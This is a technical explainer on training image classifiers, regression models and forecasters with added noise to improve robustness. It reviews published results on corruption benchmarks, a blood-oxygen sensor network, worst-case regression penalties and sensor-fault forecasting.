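Switching abruptly to noisy images can make the weight updates much too large. The method therefore rescales each noisy update to a fraction f of the average size of the updates in the last clean epoch. The main experiments used f = 0.4.

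The researchers added this schedule to ordinary training and to four existing methods. Three of them appear in the table below:

- Cutout blanks out a square of each training image.
- Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss.
- AugMix, from *AugMix* (2019), blends distorted copies of an image.

They trained WideResNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, and fine-tuned two pretrained networks on ImageNet. One was ResNet-50, which is also convolutional, and the other was a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and compares them with each other. They tested on shifted data using ImageNet-R, which contains artistic versions of ImageNet objects, such as cartoons and origami. The table shows selected error rates, in percent, without and with the noisy epochs.

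| Network | Existing method | Noise added | Clean | Corrupted (mCE) | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | none | Gaussian | 25.7 → 24.9 | 52.6 → 47.5 | – |
| WideResNet | AugMix | Gaussian | 25.2 → 24.9 | 36.9 → 35.3 | – |
| ResNet-50 | none | impulse | 25.8 → 25.1 | 89.1 → 87.3 | 63.2 → 61.8 |
| ResNet-50 | AugMix | impulse | 23.8 → 23.3 | 83.2 → 82.0 | 55.3 → 54.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Cutout | Gaussian | 24.4 → 24.5 | 88.2 → 88.0 | 61.6 → 62.5 |
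| ViT | none | Gaussian | 20.1 → 19.5 | 69.5 → 66.1 | 55.9 → 53.8 |
| ViT | AugMix | Gaussian | 17.8 → 17.5 | 62.4 → 60.8 | 48.6 → 48.6 |
| ViT | Cutout | impulse | 19.9 → 20.3 | 69.4 → 68.8 | 55.7 → 55.7 |
| ViT | SAM | impulse | 17.5 → 17.7 | 63.9 → 63.6 | 50.5 → 50.6 |

Noise training lowered most errors, including those on clean images, so it doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. Most of the exceptions occurred when a network was trained with the noise that suited it less. On ImageNet, impulse noise usually worked better for ResNet-50 and Gaussian noise for the transformer. The researchers suggest that impulse noise stops convolutional networks from relying on a few individual pixels. But on CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise lowered the convolutional network's mCE more than impulse noise did under all five training methods, so it is safer to try both.

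The gains on ImageNet are small, and the ResNet-50 they start from is unusually sensitive to corruption. Its mCE is 89.1, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich measured 76.7 for ResNet-50 in 2019. If 89.1 is a plain error rate instead of a ratio to AlexNet's errors, the gap is even wider, because the usual error rate is about 61%. A more robust baseline might gain less.

The fraction f controls a trade-off between clean error and mCE. With Gaussian noise on CIFAR-100, f = 1 gave a clean error of 25.6% and an mCE of 45.1, both better than training without noise. With f = 2, the mCE fell to 43.5 but the clean error rose to 26.9%. Without rescaling, the mCE was 43.1 and the clean error was 27.6%. More frequent noisy epochs had a similar effect, and the best results came from 5 to 10 clean epochs for each noisy one.

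The researchers also compared seven schedules, including noise that fades during training and a single switch from clean to noisy images. The alternating schedule reached the highest final accuracy on both clean and noisy images. But its clean accuracy dropped sharply after each switch to noise, and its best noisy accuracy required stopping during a noisy phase, so a single trained network may not achieve both of the best scores. The comparison did not include the obvious alternative of mixing clean and noisy images within a batch.

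### How strong the noise should be

Before 2020, experiments with Gaussian noise had given mixed results, and several showed little benefit on other corruptions. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got much better results by tuning the noise level. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 and added noise to half of the images in each batch.

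The best noise level was about σ = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. This is heavy noise, although clipping the noisy pixels to the valid range reduced its standard deviation, from 0.5 to about 0.36 for a mid-grey pixel.

Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%. Part of that gain is expected, since Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's corruptions. Excluding the three noise corruptions from the benchmark, accuracy still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%.

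Rusak and colleagues also tried drawing σ at random for each image from five values between 0.08 and 0.38. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 49.2%, but accuracy with the noise corruptions excluded was only 45.2%. They concluded that one well-chosen level is enough. Some of the difference may be due to weaker noise rather than to varying the level, because all five values were below 0.5.

The networks' tolerance for noise was measured by increasing the noise on each test image until the answer became wrong. For the median image, the noise that caused an error had a length of 39.0 before noise training and 74.8 after it. Dividing by √k, which is about 388 for these images, gives noise levels of roughly 0.10 and 0.19. Another method, in which a second network learns to generate the most confusing pixel noise it can, raised the length to 136.7, or a noise level of about 0.35. This method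 improved accuracy on the other corruptions only slightly, to 47.7%.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues found the best balance at σ = 0.1 or 0.3. Image size is a likely reason, since a 224-by-224 ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image, so a network can average away more of the noise. A noise level that works for one camera or resolution may therefore be wrong for another.

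### Whole images or patches

Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, added noise only to a randomly placed square of each training image. They had noticed that Cutout improved clean accuracy but not robustness, while noise over the whole image improved only robustness. Patch noise lies between the two methods. Very strong noise leaves almost no information in the patch, as in Cutout, and a very large patch makes the method the same as ordinary noise training.

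For each method, the researchers chose the settings that gave the most robust network while keeping clean accuracy at or above a set minimum. On CIFAR-10, this minimum allowed whole-image noise only up to σ = 0.1, but patch noise up to σ = 1. The patches were 25 pixels wide and could extend past the edge of the 32-pixel image, so an average patch covered about 40% of the image.

When a WideResNet was trained on CIFAR-10, adding noise to whole images lowered accuracy on clean images from 96.2% to 94.1%, while adding it to patches raised accuracy to 96.6%. Patch noise reduced errors on corrupted images by 20%, compared with 11% for whole-image noise. Excluding corruptions that were themselves noise, the reductions were 14% for patch noise and less than 1% for whole-image noise.

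The results for object detection were similar. In this task, a network has to locate objects as well as name them, and it is scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100.

| Training | Clean images | Images with noise of σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 33.2 | 11.6 |
| Noise on the whole image | 29.3 | 26.1 |
| Noise in patches | 34.2 | 26.1 |

Training with patches of noise still reduced clean accuracy in some cases. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's clean accuracy was 76.4% without noise, 76.0% with patches and 75.6% with whole-image noise. The larger ResNet-200 lost no clean accuracy with either kind of noise.

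Lopes and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on clean images to networks learning to ignore fine textures, which Gaussian noise obscures more than large shapes, much as blurring removes sin(10x) before sin(3x). When they showed the networks only the fine detail of each image, the network trained with noise over the whole image did badly, but the one trained with noise in patches did about as well as a network trained without noise. A patch leaves part of the image clean, so the network can still learn from the textures there.

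### Image mixing and consistency losses

A network can memorise one fixed kind of distortion and remain fragile to others. AugMix addresses this by making the distortions more varied. It applies several chains of simple operations to an image, such as rotating it or reducing the number of colours. Many operations in a row would make the image unrecognisable, so AugMix blends the results of three short chains with the original:

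A(x) = m·x + (1 − m)(w₁C₁(x) + w₂C₂(x) + w₃C₃(x)).

C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the chains. The method draws the weights m, w₁, w₂ and w₃ at random for each image, and the three w's sum to 1.

AugMix also adds a consistency loss, which penalises a network for giving different class probabilities to different versions of the same image. For three versions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, it is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

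H(p̄) − ⅓(H(p₁) + H(p₂) + H(p₃)),

where p̄ is the average of the three and H(p) = −Σ p ln p measures how spread out the probabilities are. Suppose the food app chooses between pizza and lasagne, and gives pizza a probability of 0.9 for a clean photograph and 0.6 for each of two distorted copies. The loss is 0.611 − 0.557 = 0.054, and it would be zero if all three probabilities were equal. The formula contains no label, so it rewards only stability, and training still needs the ordinary loss as well.

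Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *NoisyMix*, combined this with noise and with Mixup, which blends two training images and their labels. A blend of 70% pizza photo and 30% lasagne photo gets the label "0.7 pizza, 0.3 lasagne". NoisyMix adds random noise to the blended images and to the values in the network's hidden layers, and also multiplies them by random factors. With ResNet-50, accuracy on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R was more than 4% higher than with AugMix, and clean accuracy was about the same.

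NoisyMix long led a public ranking of corruption robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In December 2025, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues reported better results in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*. They mixed real training images with images from a generative model, and gave some of them the textures of paintings so that the network had to rely on shapes. They also applied TrivialAugment, which distorts each image with one randomly chosen operation. After 600 epochs, their best versions reached 74.9% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, compared with 72.8% for NoisyMix. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they reached 50.2%, compared with 41.3% for NoisyMix.

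They also tested adding noise to other methods, applying it in patches and excluding every noise type used in the test sets. Adding this noise to Random Erasing, which blanks out part of each image, raised accuracy on corrupted images from 48.8% to 62.4% on CIFAR-100, but only from 26.4% to 27.5% on TinyImageNet. Noise contributes less when the training images are already varied, as they are in the full stylised method. Adding both noise and Random Erasing to that method raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.7 points on CIFAR-100 and lowered it by 0.9 points on TinyImageNet.

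The ingredients of NoisyMix also do not always work well with other methods. Adding Mixup and a similar method, CutMix, to the stylised images lowered accuracy on both clean and corrupted images in all three datasets. The consistency loss lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 2.9 points on TinyImageNet. These figures are the best of three runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

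### Why correct labels can raise clean error

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how extra training examples can make a model worse on clean inputs, even when every label is correct and a perfect model exists.

A small version of their example has three inputs, and the correct answer is always the first, y = x₁. The training set contains one example, (0, 0, 1) with the answer 0. Many linear models fit it, and the learner picks the one with the smallest weights, (0, 0, 0). Adding the example (1, 1, 0) with the answer 1 changes the smallest weights that fit to (0.5, 0.5, 0). The examples don't show which of the first two inputs matters, so the learner divides the weight equally between them.

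Suppose x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated in clean data, with mean zero and variances λ₁ and λ₂. Adding the new example changes the mean squared error from λ₁ to ¼(λ₁ + λ₂). If λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 9, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.5, because the example halves the error in the first weight but introduces an error in the second, whose input varies much more. If λ₂ were 1, the mean squared error would fall to 0.5.

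In another of their examples, which is closer to noise training, the true function is a staircase. A few training points on different steps lie almost on a straight line, so a smooth curve through them has a small error. Adding slightly shifted copies of each point with the same answer forces the curve to be flat around each point. The curve then swings far from the staircase near the edges, where inputs are rare.

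In both cases, the problem is too little data for such a flexible model. In the three-input example, adding (1, 0, 0) with the answer 1 would determine all the weights correctly and bring the error to zero. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that extra examples never raise the clean error of such a linear model if the combined data cover every direction, or if the inputs vary equally in all directions. On CIFAR-10, they found that adversarial training, which uses worst-case changes instead of random noise, reduced clean accuracy less as the training set grew. This is indirect evidence about noise training, since adversarial training reduces clean accuracy far more. In tests by Rusak and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 60.5%, compared with 75.3% for one trained with Gaussian noise.

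Unlabelled data can also help. In robust self-training, a developer trains an ordinary model and uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs. The robust model then learns from these labels as well as from the altered examples, and the labels keep its predictions on clean inputs close to the ordinary model's. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression without label noise, this method removes the increase in clean-input error that robust training can cause. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training alone, with the largest gains on small training sets.

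When noise changes the best answer, more data does not remove the loss of accuracy on clean inputs. The proofs assume that an altered input has the same distribution of answers as the original, but strong noise can break this assumption. In the earlier example with 90% healthy patients, the threshold that is best under noise gives a higher error on clean inputs, however many training examples there are. A single sensor reading does not show how noisy it is, but a photograph usually does, because speckle is visible in its smooth areas. A large network can therefore, in principle, learn one rule for clean images and another for noisy ones, but only if the training data include both. This is a good reason to keep some training images clean.

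### When the trade is worth making

Suppose noise training lowers clean accuracy by a points and raises accuracy on corrupted images by b points. If every error is equally serious, the training improves overall accuracy when more than a/(a + b) of the images the model receives in use are corrupted. The table applies this formula to several of the results.

| Change to training | Clean score lost | Corrupted score gained | Break-even share |
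|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise, CIFAR-10 (Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues) | about 1 | about 66 | 1.5% |
| Gaussian noise, ImageNet, other corruptions (Rusak and colleagues) | 0.2 | 4.8 | 4% |
| Patch noise, CIFAR-100 (Siedel and colleagues) | 1.3 | 13.6 | 9% |
| Whole-image noise, object detection (Lopes and colleagues) | 3.9 | 14.5 | 21% |
| Patch noise, TinyImageNet (Siedel and colleagues) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 37% |

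The shares are rough because real corruptions differ from those in the tests. Still, noise training is clearly worthwhile for a factory camera that produces salt-and-pepper noise in one image out of ten. Training with patch noise of the kind tested on TinyImageNet would probably not help an app whose users almost always send clear photographs.

Recent methods have not removed the trade-off. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compare how filters in a network's first layers respond to clean and corrupted images early in training. They keep the half whose outputs change less and replace the rest with rearranged copies of the kept filters. Adding this method to AugMix lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C from 72.8 to 68.1 but reduced clean accuracy from 76.2% to 74.9%. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by 2.2 points, so the method again breaks even when about 37% of inputs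 are corrupted. The researchers acknowledge a consistent trade-off, although clean accuracy rose by two points in one older network, VGG19.

### Computing time

Adding noise to an image takes much less time than training a network on it. The alternating schedule needs no extra passes through the network, only a record of update sizes. Yang and colleagues measured an extra 0.3 seconds in epochs where they select filters, compared with 2,294 seconds for an epoch.

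Consistency losses make training slower because the network has to process several versions of every image. On one graphics card, Siedel and colleagues measured 18 seconds per epoch for ordinary training on CIFAR-100, 38 for NoisyMix and 48 for their stylised-image method. On TinyImageNet the times were 33, 89 and 86 seconds. Training for 600 epochs on CIFAR-100 would therefore take about eight hours with the stylised-image method, compared with three for ordinary training. The finished classifier runs as fast as one trained the ordinary way.

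## How much does noise training help regression models?

Noise training can make a regression model more accurate on both noisy and clean inputs, but it has been tested less on regression models than on image classifiers, and the results are less consistent. The measured benefit depends on how much error is acceptable in the application, because noise nearly always changes a regression model's output a little.

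### A blood-oxygen sensor

During surgery, doctors need to monitor the oxygen pressure in a patient's blood. A sensor can estimate it by flashing a light at the blood and recording the fluorescence, which rises quickly and then fades. The shape of the resulting curve depends on the oxygen pressure and the temperature. Fitting a formula to the curve required too much computation for the sensor's small processor, so the Italian company AISent used a neural network instead. Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues tested this network in *Robustness assessment and improvement of a neural network for blood oxygen pressure estimation* (2022).

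The network has six inputs: the average fluorescence in five short time intervals, and the blood temperature. Two hidden layers of 12 and 10 units lead to two outputs, the oxygen pressure at the current temperature and at 37 °C. The company had 21,650 curves from 16 types of probe and 178 light sources, and a precision instrument provided the correct output values.

With the company, the researchers chose six alterations that could occur in use:

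| Alteration | What it imitates | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Cut of the curve end | lost data | signal set to zero from 620–640 ms onwards |
| Clock offset | a badly set clock or a delay | 0–30 ms |
| Cut of the peak | a saturated sensor | signal capped at 1,300–4,000 units |
| Amplification | a different probe or light | 100–200% of the original height |
| Attenuation | a different probe or light | 50–100% of the original height |
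| Gaussian noise | electronic noise | standard deviation of 0–50 units |

These alterations don't affect the blood itself, so the original answer is still correct. The error measure is the mean absolute percentage error, the average of |f(x) − y|/y over the curves. The company set the limit at 10%, which physicians considered safe.

### Weighting alterations and errors

Arcaini and colleagues define robustness to one type of alteration as

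robustness = ∫ T(e(s)) p(s) ds.

Here, s is the strength of the alteration, e(s) is the average percentage error at that strength, and p(s) is the probability density of that strength. The tolerance T runs from 1 for a fully acceptable error to 0 for an unacceptable one.

The experiments used two versions of T. Pass-or-fail tolerance is 1 up to the 10% limit and 0 above it. Sliding tolerance falls steadily from 1 at zero error to 0 at the limit. There were also two versions of p, one that treats all strengths as equally likely and one that makes mild alterations more likely than strong ones.

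Suppose a network's error rises steadily from 4% on unaltered inputs to 14% at full-strength alteration. The error stays within the 10% limit over the first 60% of the range. If all strengths are equally likely, the network's robustness is therefore 60% under pass-or-fail tolerance and 18% under sliding tolerance. If mild alterations are more likely than strong ones, these figures rise to 84% and 29%.

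The choice also changed which alterations looked worst for the real network. The table shows the network's percent robustness when estimating oxygen pressure at the current temperature.

| Alteration | Pass-or-fail, equal strengths | Pass-or-fail, mild likelier | Sliding, equal strengths | Sliding, mild likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut of the curve end | 14.3 | 26.5 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| Clock offset | 87.1 | 98.3 | 37.2 | 48.7 |
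| Cut of the peak | 83.0 | 97.1 | 48.8 | 59.6 |
| Amplification | 81.8 | 96.7 | 28.7 | 41.0 |
| Attenuation | 66.7 | 88.9 | 33.5 | 47.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 86.3 | 98.1 | 32.9 | 45.7 |

Cutting the end of the curve is the worst alteration under all four formulas. The second worst is attenuation under pass-or-fail tolerance and amplification under sliding tolerance. Gaussian noise drops from second best to fourth best when the tolerance changes from pass-or-fail to sliding. Only the tolerance affects the ranking here, since changing the probabilities changes every figure but not the order.

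Sliding tolerance also mixes robustness with clean accuracy. The network's clean error is 3.70%, more than a third of the 10% limit, so its robustness could not exceed about 63% even if the alterations did no harm.

For the rest of the study, the researchers used pass-or-fail tolerance and weighted all alteration strengths equally, because even a rare alteration could have terrible consequences for a patient. This score is the share of tested strengths at which the average error stays within the limit. It doesn't guarantee a safe reading for every patient. Even without alterations, the network was wrong by more than 10% on 1,141 curves.

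### Three remedies

The company wanted a more robust network with few changes to the system. The table compares three remedies, again for oxygen pressure at the current temperature and in percent.

| Training | Clean error | Average robustness | Gaussian noise | Amplification | Attenuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.70 | 69.85 | 86.27 | 81.81 | 66.67 |
| Altered signals added | 3.11 | 78.05 | 78.43 | 90.90 | 100 |
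| Blended signals added | 3.08 | 64.92 | 78.43 | 54.54 | 66.67 |
| Second network | 3.32 | 78.89 | 88.24 | 100 | 100 |

The first remedy was noise training in a broad sense. Arcaini and colleagues added 6,495 altered curves to the 12,990 original training curves and retrained the network. Average robustness rose by 8.2 percentage points (the paper's "more than 13%" is a relative gain), and error on clean inputs fell by 0.59 points. Most of the rise in robustness came from attenuation, which they tested at only six strengths. The original network passed at four of them and the retrained one at all six, adding 5.6 points to average robustness.

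Robustness to Gaussian noise fell by 7.8 percentage points, from 44 of the 51 noise levels to 40. Arcaini and colleagues suggest that noise is hard to train against because it is random. This explanation is doubtful because the same retrained network became more robust to Gaussian noise when estimating the pressure at 37 °C, where the score rose from 80.39% to 84.31%. In theory, noise training is also best suited to random noise.

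The selection of training curves may be a better explanation. The researchers added only alterations that changed the average error by up to 5%, so the network did not train on noise strong enough to push it over the limit. Chance may also have played a part, since the tables give one figure for each method, with no spread over repeated training runs.

For the second remedy, Arcaini and colleagues averaged pairs of curves that had the same oxygen pressure and included at least one curve with an error above 10%. This produced 1,687 new curves and the lowest clean error, but average robustness fell by 4.9 points, and the model passed at six of the eleven amplification strengths, down from nine. The drop did not surprise them, because blending adds no examples that imitate the alterations. The average of two curves never rises above the higher one, so it can't resemble an amplified signal.

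The third remedy, incremental learning, left the original network unchanged. The researchers trained a second network on the altered curves alone and averaged the outputs of the two. This raised average robustness by 9.0 points without lowering robustness to any individual alteration. The company chose this method, which also took less training time than the first remedy.

None of the remedies helped much with curves that were missing their end, where the best score was 28.6%. This alteration removes the last of the five time intervals. For remaining weaknesses like this, the company turned to the electronics. For example, it could reduce Gaussian noise by shielding the cables better.

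These results cover one small network, and the tests used the same six types of alteration as the training.

### Training for the worst case

Instead of training on random errors, a developer can choose the model that does best under the worst errors within a limit. For linear regression, this leads to simple penalties on the weights. Let X be the table of training inputs, with one row per example and one column per feature, y the list of answers and w the weights. The aim is to find the w that minimises

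max ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖ over all allowed tables of errors Δ.

El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, limited the overall size of the errors. If the root of the sum of all squared entries of Δ is at most ρ, the worst case equals

‖y − Xw‖ + ρ‖w‖.

They interpret their method as a form of Tikhonov regularisation. A known bound on the errors determines the strength of the penalty, so the developer doesn't have to guess it.

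Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, limited the errors in each feature separately. Suppose the errors in column j form a list δⱼ of length at most cⱼ. The worst case then equals

‖y − Xw‖ + Σ cⱼ|wⱼ|.

The proof starts from the residual, y − Xw, which the errors change by −Σ wⱼδⱼ. The length of this change is at most Σ cⱼ|wⱼ|. The worst errors reach this limit because every term −wⱼδⱼ is as long as allowed and points in the same direction as the residual, so the lengths add up.

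When all the cⱼ are equal, this is the lasso, a standard method that sets many weights to exactly zero. (The lasso usually squares the first term, which changes only the strength of the penalty needed.) Moving a weight away from zero adds cⱼ per unit to the penalty, however small the weight is. A feature therefore gets a non-zero weight only if it reduces the residual by more than cⱼ per unit of weight, so a sensor with a large error bound may be left out. Ridge regression rarely removes a feature, because the square of a tiny weight adds almost nothing to its penalty.

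Random noise leads to the ridge penalty, as shown earlier. The difference is clearest when both objectives are squared:

- Random noise: ‖y − Xw‖² + nσ²‖w‖²
- Worst case, with a limit on overall size: ‖y − Xw‖² + 2ρ‖y − Xw‖‖w‖ + ρ²‖w‖²

The middle term appears only in the worst case, because the worst errors always increase the residual. Random errors are as likely to reduce a residual as to increase it, so the term averages to zero.

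The two methods can give different slopes. In the earlier example, y = 2x with inputs of variance 1 and noise of variance 0.25, random noise lowered the best slope from 2 to 1.6. Worst-case errors of the same overall size have ρ = 0.5√n, and the largest residual norm they can cause with slope b is √n(|2 − b| + 0.5|b|). This is 1.0√n at b = 2 and 1.2√n at b = 1.6, so the best slope is still 2. Lowering the slope adds to the residual twice as fast as it reduces the penalty. With random noise, a small enough reduction in the slope always lowers the expected squared error, because the squared residual it adds is at first negligible. If the worst-case errors could be larger than the inputs, with ρ above √n, the best slope would jump to 0.

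Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, limit the change to each example instead, and minimise

(1/n) Σ (|yᵢ − w·xᵢ| + δ‖w‖*)².

The norm ‖w‖* depends on how the developer measures changes to the input. If each feature can move by at most δ, the norm is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the lasso. If the length of the whole change is at most δ, the norm is the ordinary length of w, and the result resembles ridge regression. On records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features, limiting each feature separately gave almost the same weights as the lasso. All the weights become zero once δ is large enough, which never happens in ridge regression. In the example with y = 2x and Gaussian inputs, the slope stays at 2 until δ reaches about 0.8, then falls to zero at about 1.25.

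The worst-case approach suits sensors with a guaranteed maximum error. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so Xu and colleagues suggest choosing a bound that the errors exceed only with a small, stated probability.

### When a changed input needs a changed answer

A developer who adds altered examples must also give them correct answers. Rotating a photograph of a pizza by 20 degrees doesn't change the answer if the task is to identify the food, but if the task is to estimate the angle of the plate, the answer has to change by 20 degrees. In the blood-oxygen study, the answers could stay the same because the alterations affected only the measurement.

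Mixup trains a model on blends of two inputs and their answers, which are accurate only if the answer changes in a straight line between the inputs. If the true relation is y = x², blending (0, 0) and (4, 16) equally gives (2, 8), but the correct answer at 2 is 4. Blending two points that are closer together, (1.5, 2.25) and (2.5, 6.25), gives (2, 4.25), which is much more accurate. Angles are even less suitable, because the average of 10° and 350° is 180°, the opposite direction from the true midpoint of 0°.

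Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *C-Mixup*, therefore blend mostly examples with similar answers. The probability of pairing example i with example j is proportional to

exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)² / 2h²),

where the bandwidth h determines how similar the answers have to be. A very large h gives ordinary Mixup, and a very small one gives almost no mixing. Yao and colleagues compare answers instead of inputs because this is much faster and because distances between raw images say little about their content.

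The table shows how each method changed the typical error (the root mean squared error) compared with ordinary training.

| Data | Mixup | C-Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Noise from aircraft wing sections | +28.6% | −6.3% |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution | −1.7% | −5.2% |
| Exchange rates | +1.3% | −14.0% |
| Electricity use | +0.7% | −1.9% |
| Heart function from ultrasound videos | −0.2% | −4.2% |

Ordinary Mixup raised the error on three of the five datasets, while C-Mixup lowered it on all five. But blending examples with similar answers, as C-Mixup tends to do, can still create incorrect training examples. If y = x², the examples (−2, 4) and (2, 4) have the same answer, but blending them equally gives (0, 4), when the correct answer at 0 is 0. The proof that C-Mixup beats Mixup on new data from the same source excludes this case because it assumes that the answer depends on a weighted sum of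 the features and always rises with that sum.

That proof also assumes noisy inputs, but the experiments in the table add no noise to the inputs. They show that C-Mixup improves ordinary generalisation, but its effect on robustness to a noisy sensor is still an open question.

### Rare and extreme answers

Training data often contain few examples with very high or very low answers. In a master's thesis, *Classifying Continuous Labels*, Bao (2022) tested whether adding a classification task helps in such cases. The range of answers is divided into bins, and the network predicts both the number and its bin. Training adds the classification loss to the squared error. This requires no extra labelling, because the number determines the bin.

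Bao trained small networks on 2,048 points from the curve y = 2 sin(2x), with between 2 and 512 bins, and repeated each setting 16 times. The extra task helped when some answers were much more common than others, whether the data was clean, the inputs were noisy or the answers were noisy, but not when whole stretches of the input range were missing from training. The method therefore seems to address imbalance rather than noise. It also helped estimate which way objects were facing in KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car.

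Noise training can make predictions of extreme answers worse, because it flattens the model. In the example with y = 2x, the expected squared error under noise for a given true input x is

(2 − b)²x² + 0.25b².

The expected squared error is always 1.0 with slope 2, and 0.16x² + 0.64 with slope 1.6. The lower slope has a smaller error on average, but a larger one whenever x is more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, which is about 13% of cases. At three standard deviations its expected squared error is 2.08, more than double the error with slope 2. Someone who wants to predict floods or pollution peaks may therefore be better off without noise training, even if it lowers the overall error.

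A suitable error measure would reveal this. Costa and Moniz (2022), in *Robustness Evaluation of Regression Tasks with Skewed Domain Preferences*, use a relevance function φ(y), which assigns each answer an importance from 0 to 1. Their measure, SERA, adds up the squared errors on all examples with a relevance of at least t, and then integrates this sum over t from 0 to 1. An example with relevance 0.3 counts for 30% of the thresholds, so SERA equals

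Σ φ(yᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

If φ is 1 for true inputs beyond 1.5 standard deviations and 0 elsewhere, SERA favours the slope of 2.

Choosing the relevance function φ can be difficult. Costa and Moniz give the example of blood tests for Alzheimer's disease, where researchers have not settled which concentrations require treatment. They recommend recalculating the scores after shifting φ along the scale and after making it steeper or flatter. If the models' ranking changes, the choice between them depends on an uncertain judgement about relevance.

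### Recent tests in forecasting and sensing

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tests models that forecast air pollution, wind-turbine power, the condition of an electricity transformer, and road traffic from the previous 96 hours of readings. The benchmark corrupts these readings in eight ways, including Gaussian noise, drift, spikes, stuck sensors and missing data, but leaves the values to be predicted unchanged. Its main score is a model's error under the most harmful fault divided by its error on uncorrupted readings.

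None of the seven remedies helped consistently across datasets and models. For air pollution and wind power, noise was usually the most harmful fault, and the score improved most with adversarial training and with randomised training, which disturbs the training inputs at random. For traffic, stuck sensors and missing data did the most damage, and training on related faults worked best. When Windmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random seeds, training on related faults raised the score in some runs and lowered it in others for air pollution and wind power.

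Randomised training had little effect on accuracy on clean data where the damage came mainly from missing or stuck readings. The average squared error on clean data rose by 0.009 for the transformer data and fell by 0.007 for the traffic data. These changes were small compared with the clean errors themselves, which were between about 0.4 and 0.7 for most of the models.

The best remedy may depend on what the model predicts as well as on the sensors. When the transformer models predicted all seven quantities 96 hours ahead, stuck sensors or missing data did the most damage. When they predicted only the oil temperature, faults in the values themselves, such as noise or drift, did more damage.

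Forecasts can also depend on uncertain future inputs, such as tomorrow's expected demand for electricity. *SLiDE* (2026) retrained several forecasting models with Gaussian noise in these future inputs, at half of each input's standard deviation. On simulated data from a vibrating system, two models beat the SLiDE model without noise but fell behind it when noise was added. The best model on clean data may not be the best after noise training, so a developer who expects noisy inputs has reason to compare models after that training. The experiment does not measure the benefit of noise training, which would require testing the same models on noisy inputs after training on clean ones.

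Some models feed each prediction back in as the next input, so small errors can build up. *Mamba-Assisted Non-Markovian Closure for Reduced-Order Modeling* (2026), which describes a fast approximation to physical simulations, uses noise training to prepare its model for these errors. Training starts without noise, adds it after 10% of the steps, and removes it for the last 20% so that the model can refine its fit. The noise level is 0.0005 on normalised inputs. By the formula for small noise, this adds a penalty of 0.00000025 for a slope of 1, which matters only if the model's other errors are also extremely small.

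A model's design can matter as much for robustness as its training. *Hybrid Physics-AI Framework of Body Center of Mass Dynamics from Wrist-Worn Sensors* (2026) compares several ways of estimating a person's movement from a wrist sensor. Under strong Gaussian noise, a model based purely on body mechanics did worse than always predicting the average. A neural network that received this model's output probably inherited its sensitivity to noise. One version that trained the mechanics model and the network together was accurate and fairly robust.

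Noise in the target values can distort forecasting tests, because these values are themselves sensor readings. *SynTSBench* (2025) addresses this by using artificial data and measuring errors against both the noisy values and the clean signal. If the noise is independent of the forecast, the squared error against the noisy values is higher on average by σ², the variance of the noise. The strongest noise in the benchmark has ten times the power of the signal. For a signal with variance 1, a perfect forecast would then have a mean squared error of 10 against the noisy values, and always predicting the average would have one of 11, so an excellent model would look only slightly better than a useless one.

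Evidence on noise training is most limited for regression on ordinary tables of data. The small regression tests by Levene and Harris add noise during testing, not training. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) studies TabPFN, a model pretrained on artificial tables, but its tests add irrelevant columns and wrong labels rather than errors in the input values. A developer with a noisy table can start with ridge regression or the lasso, where the theory is exact, but will find little published evidence on how much noise training would help a neural network.

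## Does robustness carry over to kinds of noise and data not seen in training?

Training a model with noise usually makes it more robust to similar noise, but may not help with other kinds and sometimes makes the model handle them worse. Robustness to artificial noise also only weakly predicts how well a model handles natural changes in the data, such as photographs from another country.

### Training on one noise and testing on another

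Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared three standard networks with people on distorted photographs. People saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair. In 82,880 trials covering twelve kinds of distortion, people were more robust than the networks to nearly every kind. Under strong noise, one network answered "bottle" almost every time.

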